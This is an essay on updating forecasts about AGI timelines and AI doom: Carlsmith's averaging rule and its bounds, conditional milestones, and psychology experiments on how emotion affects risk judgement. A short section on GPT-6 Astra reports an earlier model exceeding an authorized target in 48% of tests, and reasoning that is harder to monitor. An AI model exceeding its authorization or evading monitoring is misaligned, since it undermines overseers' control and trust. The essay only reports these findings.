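Dan's feelings pushed him too far, but in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) is more concerned with feelings that arrive too late. Although the essay is about the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, which he calls "doom", and not about arrival dates, the rules he uses apply to any credence, including those in a timeline.

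Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013 and laughed, asking whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. The arguments later persuaded him and he went to work on the subject, but the danger still didn't feel real. He could picture the flames and charred cities of a nuclear war, but when he asked someone how to picture AI killing everyone, the answer was "whirling knives". He still had a gut expectation that life would go on as normal (an *alief*, in Gendler's terms).

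At the time he took this as a warning about the arguments, since gut feelings can be right when explicit reasoning is wrong. He still thinks so, but he now gives his own gut feelings about AI less weight because they have failed to reflect things he already knew. He had expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory that predicted a break in the trend, but the models of early 2023 still startled him. That April he opened a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated town, and felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming soon, and he hadn't doubted it.

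People can predict an event correctly and still react emotionally as though it were news, even though it shouldn't change their forecast much. A friend of Carlsmith's calls catching this "noticing your non-confusion". Carlsmith compares it to the shock of men who enlist knowing that trenches are horrible and then experience them, and of patients who have always known that they would die and then see their scans. He also quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who points out that abstraction is a feature of your mind and not of the world; the Second World War was also abstract to people in 1935.

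### Predictable direction, zero expected size

People sometimes say that a good reasoner can never predict which way their credence will move. Carlsmith shows that this is wrong. Suppose you are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election, and are about to open a newspaper that will tell you for certain. You should be 99% confident that your credence is about to rise. What stops you from raising it now is that the likely rise is one point and the unlikely fall is 99 points:

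0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−99) = 0.

You can predict the likely direction of a change in your credence, but the expected change must be zero. Your credence today must equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If that average were higher than your credence today, you would already be expecting evidence that you hadn't taken into account.

Timeline forecasts involve predictable changes of this sort. Someone who gives AGI a 28% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 should be 72% confident that this credence will eventually fall to zero. That isn't a reason to lower it today, because there is also a 28% chance that it will rise to 100%.

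Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was still in the future when he wrote. Imagine that you give an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, your probability of doom will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Your probability of doom today should then be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But while GPT-6 is distant and abstract, it may not frighten you much, and you may guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would put your estimate at only 20%. Your current estimate would then be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. If you would in fact go to 50% once you saw the model, 18% is too low by your own standards.

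The mistake could cost you money. Suppose you agree today that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, you will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. You expect to value the ticket at $20, so this looks like a good deal. When the model arrives you value it at $50, and you have to part with it for $30. (Carlsmith asks the reader to assume that such a ticket could pay out.)

He thinks he made this mistake himself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he put the probability of doom by 2070 at about 5%, and the probability that people would be able to build the advanced, goal-directed systems in the argument by then at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8%, so his figures implied that, if he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine.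 On reflection, he expected to be more scared than that. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to above 10%.

Carlsmith argues that people should generally expect their beliefs to move toward what they now think is true, because evidence usually favours the truth. People who think doom unlikely should mostly expect to become less worried, so it is a bad sign if they keep getting more worried. He allows an exception, which he credits to Grace, in which a boat passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passenger, so the risk of death is now 8%. It will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears, even though the passenger will probably survive. Someone who thinks AGI likely and doom unlikely can expect their worry to rise in the same way as the years pass without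 an AI winter. But the passenger's estimate rises by only two percentage points, which wouldn't justify a jump to 50%.

### How far a credence may be expected to rise

The averaging rule also limits large changes. You should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that your credence will grow x-fold: at most a 50% chance that it will double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The proof is short. Let c be your credence today and C your credence at some later time, which you don't yet know. Let q be the probability you now give to C being at least x times c. Credences can't be negative, so even if C turned out to be zero in every other case, its average would be at least q × xc. By the averaging rule that average is c. Therefore

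c ≥ q × x × c, and so q ≤ 1/x.

The bound also covers the chance of *ever* reaching xc, because the later time can be the first day you reach it, or some distant final day if you never do.

Carlsmith applies the bound to a sceptic who had put the probability of doom at one in five million, or 0.00002%. The sceptic should see at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever going above 0.2%. It would be inconsistent for them to think GPT-6 is more likely than not to be impressive if that would move them to 1%. The bound applies equally to people who are 99.99% sure of doom, who should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%. For timelines, someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2030 at 10% should see at most a one in seven chance of ever reaching 70%.

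It also counts against mood swings. Suppose Faye gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance on dull days and a 60% chance on days when she has seen something exciting. If evidence alone moves her, the chance that she goes from 30% to 60% is at most 1/2. On the way back, her credence that AGI *won't* arrive by 2030 rises from 40% to 70%, which has a chance of at most 4/7. A full swing therefore has a probability of at most 2/7, and five in a row have a probability below 0.2%. If Faye expects to swing back and forth every week, she can't think that evidence alone is moving her.

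Carlsmith reports swings in his own views about doom. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, with different parts standing out on different days. If so, each of Faye's moods may draw on real considerations, and she might do better to write all those considerations down together than to trust today's mood.

The bound applies to considered credences, and many numbers that people give in conversation are not considered. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed to give the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40. This ten-billion-fold increase within a few seconds shows only that they had no settled number. He treats his own 5% similarly. By the rule, he should have thought there was at most a 50% chance that it would double, and it soon did. He might have received strong evidence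 in between, but he thinks he may simply have been wrong, and that people in this position should say "oops" and move to the better number rather than try to stay consistent with a mistake.

### Writing the conditionals down

A timeline version of the GPT-6 example needs a milestone and two conditional forecasts. Suppose Emma gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will complete, unaided, a software project that would take a skilled engineer three months. If that happens, she would put AGI by 2030 at 40%, and if it doesn't, at 10%. Her forecast today should be

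0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%.

When the milestone arrives, Emma watches a recording of the system at work and raises her forecast to 70%. If 70% is the right response to the milestone, her earlier forecast should have been 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. Even if she had thought AGI by 2030 impossible without the milestone, it should have been 0.6 × 70% = 42%. So either her earlier 40% was too low or her present 70% is too high, unless she has learned something beyond the milestone's arrival. If she has, she should be able to say what it was, for example that the system cost a hundredth of what she expected.

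If Emma had written down only the 28%, her jump would look like ordinary learning from an important event, and if she had written down nothing, she could tell herself she had always been at about 50%. To prevent either, she has to record in advance the probability of the milestone and both conditional forecasts, along with definitions of the milestone and of AGI that someone else could apply. She can also check that the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities that the milestone does and doesn't happen, average to her public forecast.

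The same record also shows when a reaction is too weak. If the milestone arrives and Emma stays at 28%, she has broken her own prediction just as she did at 70%. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes see the thing they had feared but, because they are in the same old apartment wearing the same old socks, decide that it can't be what they had in mind. Emma might also stay at 28% after the milestone is missed because it was "nearly there". She would then be planning to raise her forecast if the milestone is met but not lower it if the milestone is missed, which breaks the averaging rule.

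Emma's record doesn't show which of her estimates was wrong. Perhaps 40% was too low because she couldn't properly imagine the milestone in advance, like the men who enlisted, or perhaps 70% is too high because the recording dazzled her. Waiting until 2030 won't settle it, because either outcome fits both estimates. She can check whether the 70% survives a month, but if it fades, that could mean that the excitement wore off or that she got used to something important. Only a large number of such conditional estimates, scored against what happened, would show whether her early estimates or her later reactions tend to be better.

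Some forecasters already do part of this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt compared the year's progress with one possible version of very fast progress, in which models would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. This is a much better way to judge the year's progress than asking whether it felt fast.

### Whether to trust the gut up close

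Carlsmith asks people to take account now of a fear they expect to have later, which makes sense only if that fear will be a good guide. His own counterexample is a flying phobia. If you have one, you know a crash will seem much more probable once you board the plane, but you shouldn't raise your estimate today. The averaging rule doesn't require you to, because your estimate on the plane won't be a response to evidence.

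He calls this a judgement call. On AI he mostly sides with his future self, who will have more data. He also trusts people who are close to a thing when its meaning is hard to grasp. The soldier knows what a casualty is, even though the journalist may have the accurate count. This comparison seems less helpful for timelines than for fear, because a person who encounters a powerful model may come to understand what AGI would be like without learning much about when it will arrive.

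In *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock (2016) asked 60 adults who were very anxious about flying and 55 who had little or no such anxiety to imagine events, such as a collision five minutes after take-off, and rate how probable each one was. The anxious group gave flying mishaps higher probabilities. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they also gave higher probabilities to unrelated misfortunes, such as lightning setting their house on fire.

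Everyone answered an online questionnaire, so the study doesn't test whether a phobic person's estimate rises on the plane. But the phobic respondents gave high estimates even away from a plane, which suggests that distance alone doesn't make an estimate calm. Estimating well before a flight may not help much either, because many people with the phobia are more anxious for days or weeks beforehand, according to the review *Processes Contributing to the Maintenance of Flying Phobia*. Similarly, a forecaster who has dreaded AGI for years may have no calm estimate to go back to.

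Mavromoustakos and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which phobic and non-phobic people gave equivalent answers to impersonal questions, such as how many people die in commercial airline accidents. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a worried forecaster might first ask when AI will be able to do most office work, and then when it will take their own job.

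The phobia is an easy case because accident records show how rarely planes crash, so anybody can check that the frightened passenger is wrong, both at home and in the air. AGI has no such records, so nobody can look up whether a person shaken by a new model is more like the passenger or the soldier. Their own history may help a little. Someone who raised their forecast to 70% after each of the last five launches, and drifted back every time without any bad news, has good reason to discount a sixth jump.

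### After the release of GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so the event in Carlsmith's example has now happened. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of an advanced mathematics benchmark, that it can find and exploit previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Many people would call that scary smart. A reader who accepted the 80%, 20% and 10% in 2023, and who agrees that Astra qualifies, should have moved from 18% to 20% on that evidence. Moving to 50% would be the mistake Carlsmith predicted, unless something else the reader has learned since 2023 explains the rest of the increase.

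OpenAI also reports that Astra never went beyond an authorized target in a test where its predecessor did so 48% of the time. That result might lower someone's probability of doom, while the mathematics score makes them expect AGI sooner.

The release also shows that the example is a flawed test. Carlsmith let readers decide what "scary smart" means, so their reaction is part of the condition. A frightened user can decide that the condition was met, an unmoved user can decide that it wasn't, and both can say that their 2023 forecasts held up.

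A benchmark makes a better milestone. ARC-AGI-3 gives models unfamiliar game-like puzzles without explaining the rules, and the best models scored below 1% when it came out. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that its creator, François Chollet, said then that any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI. GPT-6 Astra brought rapid improvement, and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet described progress as twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier. He had publicly committed to the direction of this change before knowing the result, which is a good defence against the charge that he was carried away. But he hadn't committed to a number, so we can't tell from his commitment whether he moved his forecast too far.

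People can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when it includes a number. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software for running the test and 99.9% with software that lets the model keep its reasoning from one request to the next. Someone who had written "if a model passes 90%" could argue that Astra had passed or that it hadn't. The scores also didn't settle whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, whereas Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

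### What an onlooker may infer

Bayes' theorem also applies to people who see others get emotional. Suppose an onlooker thinks a person with an early date is equally likely to have copied it or worked it out carefully. Suppose also that 80% of copiers and 60% of careful analysts show emotion. Out of 100 copiers and 100 analysts, 140 will show emotion, 80 of them copiers. Seeing emotion should therefore raise the onlooker's probability that the person copied the date from 50% to 57%.

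With these rates, calm is more informative than emotion. Only 20 copiers and 40 analysts show no emotion, so seeing that someone is calm should lower the onlooker's estimate that the person is a copier from 50% to 33%. For emotion alone to raise that estimate from 50% to 90%, copiers would have to show it nine times as often as analysts do. If analysts are the more emotional group, perhaps because they believe their forecasts more firmly, emotion is evidence against copying. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates.

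An onlooker who is 80% sure that people who forecast early dates are copying will be 84% sure after seeing one of them get excited. The onlooker may feel that the excitement revealed the copying, but they were already almost that sure.

It would be more useful to ask the person what evidence would change their forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they copied it, and that 70% of people who work out their own forecasts can give a good answer, compared with 20% of people who copy them. A good answer then lowers the probability of copying to 22%, and a poor one raises it to 73%. A copied date may still be right, because the person it came from may have worked it out.

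## Experiments on feelings aroused by the risk itself

Dan's exciting afternoon with a new model should have moved his forecast by only about four percentage points, but real people may respond quite differently. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people's feelings about hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and electric shocks relate to their judgements about them.

Few of these experiments ask for a probability that anyone could later check. Most ask people to rate how risky something is, to name a price for avoiding it, or to choose between two options. A feeling could change all of these responses without changing a person's timeline. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years might watch a frightening film, start calling AGI "very risky", and spend money preparing for it, without changing the 20% estimate.

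### The affect heuristic

The riskier people think an activity is, the less beneficial they tend to rate it. They tend to rate vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial. In reality, the riskier activities that remain in use should tend to be the more beneficial ones, because people tend to ban or give up activities that are very risky and nearly useless.

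Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, linked this pattern to feelings. They asked people to rate the risks and benefits of activities, and to rate the activities on scales such as good to bad and nice to awful. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

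Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed an explanation, which they called the affect heuristic. It works roughly like this:

1. Over a lifetime, people come to associate good or bad feelings with their images of things, such as a cooling tower or a mushroom cloud.
2. When someone asks how risky nuclear power is, these images come to mind along with the feelings.
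3. Recalling accident records and weighing them up takes effort, so people consult their overall feeling instead.
4. If the feeling is bad, they answer that nuclear power is risky. When someone asks about its benefits, they consult the same feeling and answer that it isn't very beneficial.

If consulting a feeling is the quick method, people should rely on it more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues tested this on 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, on seven-point scales. Roughly half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, while an on-screen clock turned from green to red, and the rest had no time limit.

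For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. They also calculated a correlation across items for each student, leaving out two extreme items. Those correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

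Hurrying seems to strengthen the link, but the evidence is limited. Even the students who could take their time spent only about five and a half seconds on each rating, so neither group did anything like the work that goes into a careful timeline.

Experts' judgments of risk can also follow their feelings. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey in which toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals from bad to good, then judged the risk from a tiny exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. The researchers set each exposure relative to that chemical's threshold, so the risks should all have been low and about equal. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated worse, with a median correlation of −0.50 between rating and judged risk.

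Familiarity may help more. Slovic and colleagues also report Yoav Ganzach's study of financial analysts. The analysts expected the unfamiliar stocks they liked to have high returns and low risk, but when they knew the stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk. No one knows AGI the way an analyst can know a stock, so AI researchers might judge it more like the analysts judged unfamiliar stocks, though this is a guess because the study didn't involve AI.

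### Telling people about only the risk or only the benefit

Finucane and colleagues tested in a second experiment whether changing someone's view of a technology's risks would change their view of its benefits. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. Each student read about only one of high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits.

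The low-risk passage described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage contained no information about benefits.

Individual students were less predictable than these averages. The passages moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, did not change in 31%, and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

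*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high risks lowered people's ratings of the benefits by about 1.0 points, reading about low risks raised them by about 0.7, and reading about high benefits lowered ratings of the risks by about 0.6. Reading about low benefits did not raise ratings of the risks, although the theory predicts that it would. The only two exceptions in the original experiment were in this same condition, so this part of the theory is probably wrong, or at least much weaker than the rest.

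Efendic and colleagues report correlations of −0.87 in one country and −0.84 in the other, compared with about −0.75 in the original study. These figures make the effect look more regular than it is, because each comes from only 12 data points, one for each combination of a technology and a type of passage. They don't measure how closely any one person's ratings of risk and benefit are linked.

The two experiments also don't establish that feelings cause the link. A student who reads that regulators watch every nuclear plant could reason that the government wouldn't go to such trouble over something useless. People might also just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that feelings may not be the explanation, and mention later research in which the examples people recalled affected their risk judgements more than their feelings did.

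### Why a risk rating isn't a timeline

The affect heuristic could change Carla's views about AI without changing her timeline. Her 20% chance of AGI within five years included a 2% chance of disaster and a 12% chance of much better lives. Suppose she reads an alarming article and, as the heuristic predicts, comes to think disaster more likely (4%) and much better lives less likely (6%). Her timeline can stay at 20% if she now thinks that AGI, once it arrives, would have a 20% chance of leading to disaster (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%) and a 30% chance of leading to much better lives (0.2 × 0.3 = 6%).

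A change in her timeline alone couldn't produce this result. If Carla raised the 20% to 40% and changed nothing else, her estimates of both outcomes would double, to 4% and 24%. When someone's estimates of the harm and the benefit from AI move in opposite directions, they must have changed their mind about what AGI would do, whether or not they also changed their mind about when it will arrive.

Ratings of risk resemble a timeline even less than Carla's percentages do. Someone whose rating rises from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale may think the harm is more likely, or just as likely but worse. The heuristic also doesn't clearly predict whether feelings would make a date earlier or later. Someone who thinks of AGI's arrival as the danger might judge it more likely because they dread it, and someone who thinks of it as the benefit might do the same because they look forward to it. Strong feelings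 of both kinds would then produce earlier dates, but the rating experiments didn't test this.

### Risk as feelings

While the affect heuristic is about judgements, *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) focuses more on behaviour and on cases where people's feelings and judgements conflict. For instance, many people are terrified of flying even though they know a crash is unlikely.

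They distinguish two ways emotion can enter a decision. *Anticipated* emotions are those you expect to feel later, such as regret if you don't retrain and AI then takes your job. You can weigh that regret calmly, like any other consequence. *Anticipatory* emotions are those you feel now, such as dread when you think about losing the job. Decision theories had mostly included only anticipated emotions.

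According to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, a risk can affect behaviour in two ways. People may assess how likely and how bad the outcomes are and act on that assessment, or the situation may directly arouse a feeling that drives what they do. The two interact, since thinking about a danger can frighten people and fear can change how they assess it. When the assessment and the feeling conflict, people often act on the feeling. For example, a driver skidding on an icy road may slam on the brakes out of fear, despite knowing that they should steer into the skid.

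Loewenstein and colleagues argue that feelings depend heavily on how vividly people can imagine an outcome and how soon it might happen, and only weakly on its probability. They explain that feelings come largely from mental images, which look much the same at any probability. If you picture yourself winning ten million dollars in a lottery, the picture is the same whether the odds are one in 10,000 or one in ten million, but it would change if the prize were $10,000.

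They cite experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. The researchers told them how strong the shock would be and how likely they were to get it, and measured their heart rate and skin conductance. People reacted more to the prospect of a stronger shock, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. In a study of investments, the probabilities of gains and losses affected how much people would pay, but had much less effect on how much they expected to worry.

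If dread of AGI behaves like dread of an electric shock, it is a poor guide to the probability a person assigns to AGI. Someone might feel about as frightened at 5% as at 50%. The dread would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and anyone who inferred their probability from it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Research on flood insurance shows that experience can change behaviour separately from expectations. People who have been through a flood, or know someone who has, are more likely to buy insurance. Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence that this difference remains after allowing for how likely people think a flood is.

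Fear can also discourage people from finding out more. Visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer that varied in how frightening they were. Those who saw the most frightening film cut down on smoking more than the others, but were less willing to have an X-ray. They are a counterexample to Brady's argument that fear prompts people to look for evidence. Similarly, a person frightened by AI might change careers but stop reading about AI, leaving their forecast out of date.

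### Prices for avoiding a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked people for the most they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20, or a possible electric shock that would be brief but painful. Loewenstein and colleagues report the prices from an earlier version of the paper:

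| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid the cash loss rose eighteenfold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. If the shock amount had also risen eighteenfold, people who would pay $10 at 99% would have paid about 56 cents at 1%.

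The difference between the shock and the $20 loss might have come from the arithmetic, since a 1% chance of losing $20 is easy to value and a shock has no obvious price. Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's comparisons makes this less likely, because both prizes in it had a dollar value. Students paid more attention to probability when the prize was $500 off their tuition than when it was a $500 coupon for a dream trip to Paris and Rome. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred a prize that aroused little feeling when they were certain to get it, but preferred one that aroused strong feeling when they had only a small chance of getting it.

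The researchers in these experiments told people the probabilities, so someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock would presumably have answered "1%" if asked how likely it was. The prices therefore show that people can have the right estimate and make little use of it, but not that feelings distort the estimate itself.

The same could happen with AGI. A parent who lowers their probability of an AI disaster from 10% to 1% might still make almost the same sacrifices to prepare for it. They might also pay far too much for complete safety. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which people would pay considerably more to reduce an insect spray's poisoning risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than to reduce it from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second reduction is twice as large.

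### Choices between medicines

Attention to probability matters most when people choose between risks. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some probability of a side effect. They also made the same choices with monetary losses in place of the side effects, each loss equal to the amount they had said they would pay to avoid that side effect.

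Suppose a student values avoiding fever at 20 francs and avoiding insomnia at 25. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are

0.15 × 20 = 3.00 francs and 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs,

so the student should take the drug that might cause insomnia. A student who ignored the probabilities and compared only the side effects would choose the fever instead.

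The students took the option with the better expected value 61.0% of the time when choosing between losses of money, but only 49.4% of the time when choosing between drugs. On average they reversed 46.4% of their choices between the two versions, compared with the 50% expected if they had flipped a coin each time.

This gap could be partly an artefact. A loss of 20 francs is already in money, but a student asked to put a price on insomnia may give a figure that doesn't reflect how much they mind it. The drug with the better expected value might then not be the better one for that student. In another experiment, Pachur and colleagues avoided this problem by recording which information people looked at, and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when outcomes aroused stronger feelings. They also found a similar gap in choices between pleasant outcomes, such as hotel amenities,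 so the gap isn't limited to fear.

In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues found the affect gap again among 153 psychology students in Belgium. They tested whether strong feelings make people ignore probabilities by using up mental capacity, in which case telling people to hurry should widen the gap. Telling them to hurry didn't widen it, and the difference in the quality of their choices shrank slightly.

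Hurrying did strengthen the link between risk and benefit ratings in the experiment by Finucane and colleagues. The two experiments measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. But someone who neglects probabilities because an outcome frightens them may still do so when given more time. They might do better to write the probabilities down and calculate with them.

### Experiments closer to a stated probability

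Feelings can change experts' decisions even when the probability stays the same. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a mental patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. Follow-up studies suggested that the first wording called up frightening images, such as "some guy going crazy and killing someone", while the second called up an image of one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody.

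A forecaster could get a similar effect by saying that AGI arrives by 2030 in "20 out of 100 possible futures" instead of saying that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by then. Both statements give the same probability, but readers might find the first more alarming.

People sometimes act on a feeling while stating the correct odds. In an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans out of 100 over a bowl with 1 out of 10. They said they knew the odds were worse, but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. These people would have done well if the researchers had scored their stated probabilities.

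Slovic and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which people estimated how many deaths various causes produce. They tended to overestimate homicides, fires and tornadoes, and underestimate diabetes, stroke and asthma. Death records show that these estimates were wrong, so the study bears more directly on forecasting than any experiment with prices. But it doesn't isolate the effect of feelings, because newspapers report more homicides than deaths from asthma, and people may have just remembered more examples of homicide. Slovic and colleagues suggest that feelings contribute too, because the examples people remember are often upsetting.

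Participants in the flying phobia study also estimated probabilities, but the researchers compared people who were already anxious with people who weren't, so the study can't show that anxiety caused the higher estimates. Neither study shows how a frightening AI system affects people's timelines, but both are reasons to think feelings might influence probability estimates as well as ratings and prices.

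### A demonstration and a trend line

None of these experiments asked people when AGI will arrive, so applying them to timelines requires inference. Suppose Gita watches an AI agent run a small company for an afternoon, while Hugo studies a chart of benchmark scores over five years. Gita comes away with vivid images of something happening now, while Hugo comes away with a trend line.

If the risk-as-feelings hypothesis is right, Gita will probably feel more than Hugo, and may do more about it. The chart could easily be the better evidence about dates, because it shows how fast AI has been improving. A single demonstration doesn't show that, and a company may have chosen it because it went well. Hugo might reasonably raise his probability of AGI by 2030 but keep his twenty-year plans, while Gita might start retraining the next morning without changing her probability. Someone who judged their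 timelines by their behaviour would wrongly conclude that Gita expects AGI sooner than Hugo does.

The demonstration could also distort Gita's estimate. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorist acts than against death from all causes, which includes terrorism. The study measured prices, but a vivid story could affect probabilities in a similar way. After watching the agent, Gita might give "AI agents that run companies lead to AGI by 2030" a higher probability than she gave "AGI by 2030" the day before. If she writes down both, she can see whether the first is higher, which is impossible if her probabilities are consistent. She should then ask whether she learned something from the demonstration that should raise the second figure, or whether it only made one route to AGI easier to picture.

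People tend to fear a danger more when it is close, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 will probably be more frightened than someone who expects it in 2048. Frightened people would then expect AGI earlier on average even if fear had never changed anyone's forecast. A survey that finds this correlation therefore doesn't show whether fear influenced the forecasts.

### Ratings of AI advisers

Some recent experiments study feelings and judgements about AI risk directly, but the risks are those of using a product. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), Reani, He and Bao had 1,256 people use an AI financial adviser, designed to seem either more human or less human, and asked how risky it would be to follow its advice. People who found the adviser more human had more trust in its competence and warmth, and those with more trust tended to rate the risk lower.

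Warmth lowered the perceived risk, as the affect heuristic would predict. But belief in the adviser's competence isn't simply a feeling, so only part of the result supports the heuristic. The results also depended on how much people knew about finance. Among those who knew little, people who found the adviser more human trusted its competence more and, through that trust, rated the risk lower. Among those who knew a lot, people who found the adviser more human rated the risk higher.

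The analysis starts from how human each person found the adviser, which the researchers measured but couldn't assign. Trusting people may be readier both to see a chatbot as human and to follow its advice, which would produce some of the same pattern. Reani and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, human-like cues made people see a chatbot's information as more accurate and less risky. In another, perceived risk rose and fell as an agent's appearance became more human.

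Deciding whether to follow a chatbot's investment advice is very different from estimating when AGI will arrive. A friendly adviser could make someone less afraid of AI without changing their timeline, or could make AGI seem closer by seeming so human. To test whether emotional engagement affects forecasts, researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same facts about a new AI system, one as a gripping film and the other as a table of results. Both groups would then estimate the probability of reaching each of twenty AI milestones within a year. Comparing the forecasts would show whether vividness changed them, and comparing the groups' Brier scores a year later would show whether it made them less accurate.

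## Experiments on emotions carried over from elsewhere

A gripping film about AI arouses feelings about AI, but a forecaster may also be in a mood that has nothing to do with it. Researchers can induce such incidental emotions in randomly chosen participants, which makes it easier to tell whether a feeling changed their judgement.

### A death in the newspaper

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic event and then estimate how common various risks were. Reading the report raised their estimates for many risks. People who read about a fatal stabbing raised their estimates for natural hazards as much as for homicide, although Johnson and Tversky had expected the increase to be largest for risks similar to the event in the report. A happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

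If the story had simply reminded people of other murders, their estimates for homicide should have risen most. The general increase suggests their mood was responsible. These estimates of how often things happen also resemble forecasts more than prices for avoiding an electric shock do.

A forecaster could use this result to check whether their mood is affecting their timelines. Along with AGI, they could forecast a few unrelated misfortunes, such as a recession or a major flood. If their probabilities for all of these have risen since last month, their mood is a likelier explanation than anything that happened in AI. Nobody seems to have tried this with timelines, and it would work less well for someone who doesn't see AGI as a misfortune.

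### Why fear and anger might differ

Johnson and Tversky's result suggests that what matters is whether a feeling is good or bad. Fear and anger should then both make people pessimistic about risks, as *Recalled emotions and risk judgments*, a field study of the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, points out. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed a different account, the *appraisal-tendency framework*:

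1. Each emotion comes with a typical way of seeing a situation. Frightened people feel uncertain about what will happen and unable to control it. Angry people feel certain about what happened and believe that somebody was in control.
2. This way of seeing things outlasts the event that caused the emotion, and people apply it to the next matter they consider without noticing.
3. To a frightened person, the next risk looks unpredictable and uncontrollable, so they rate it higher. To an angry person it looks predictable and controllable, so they rate it lower.

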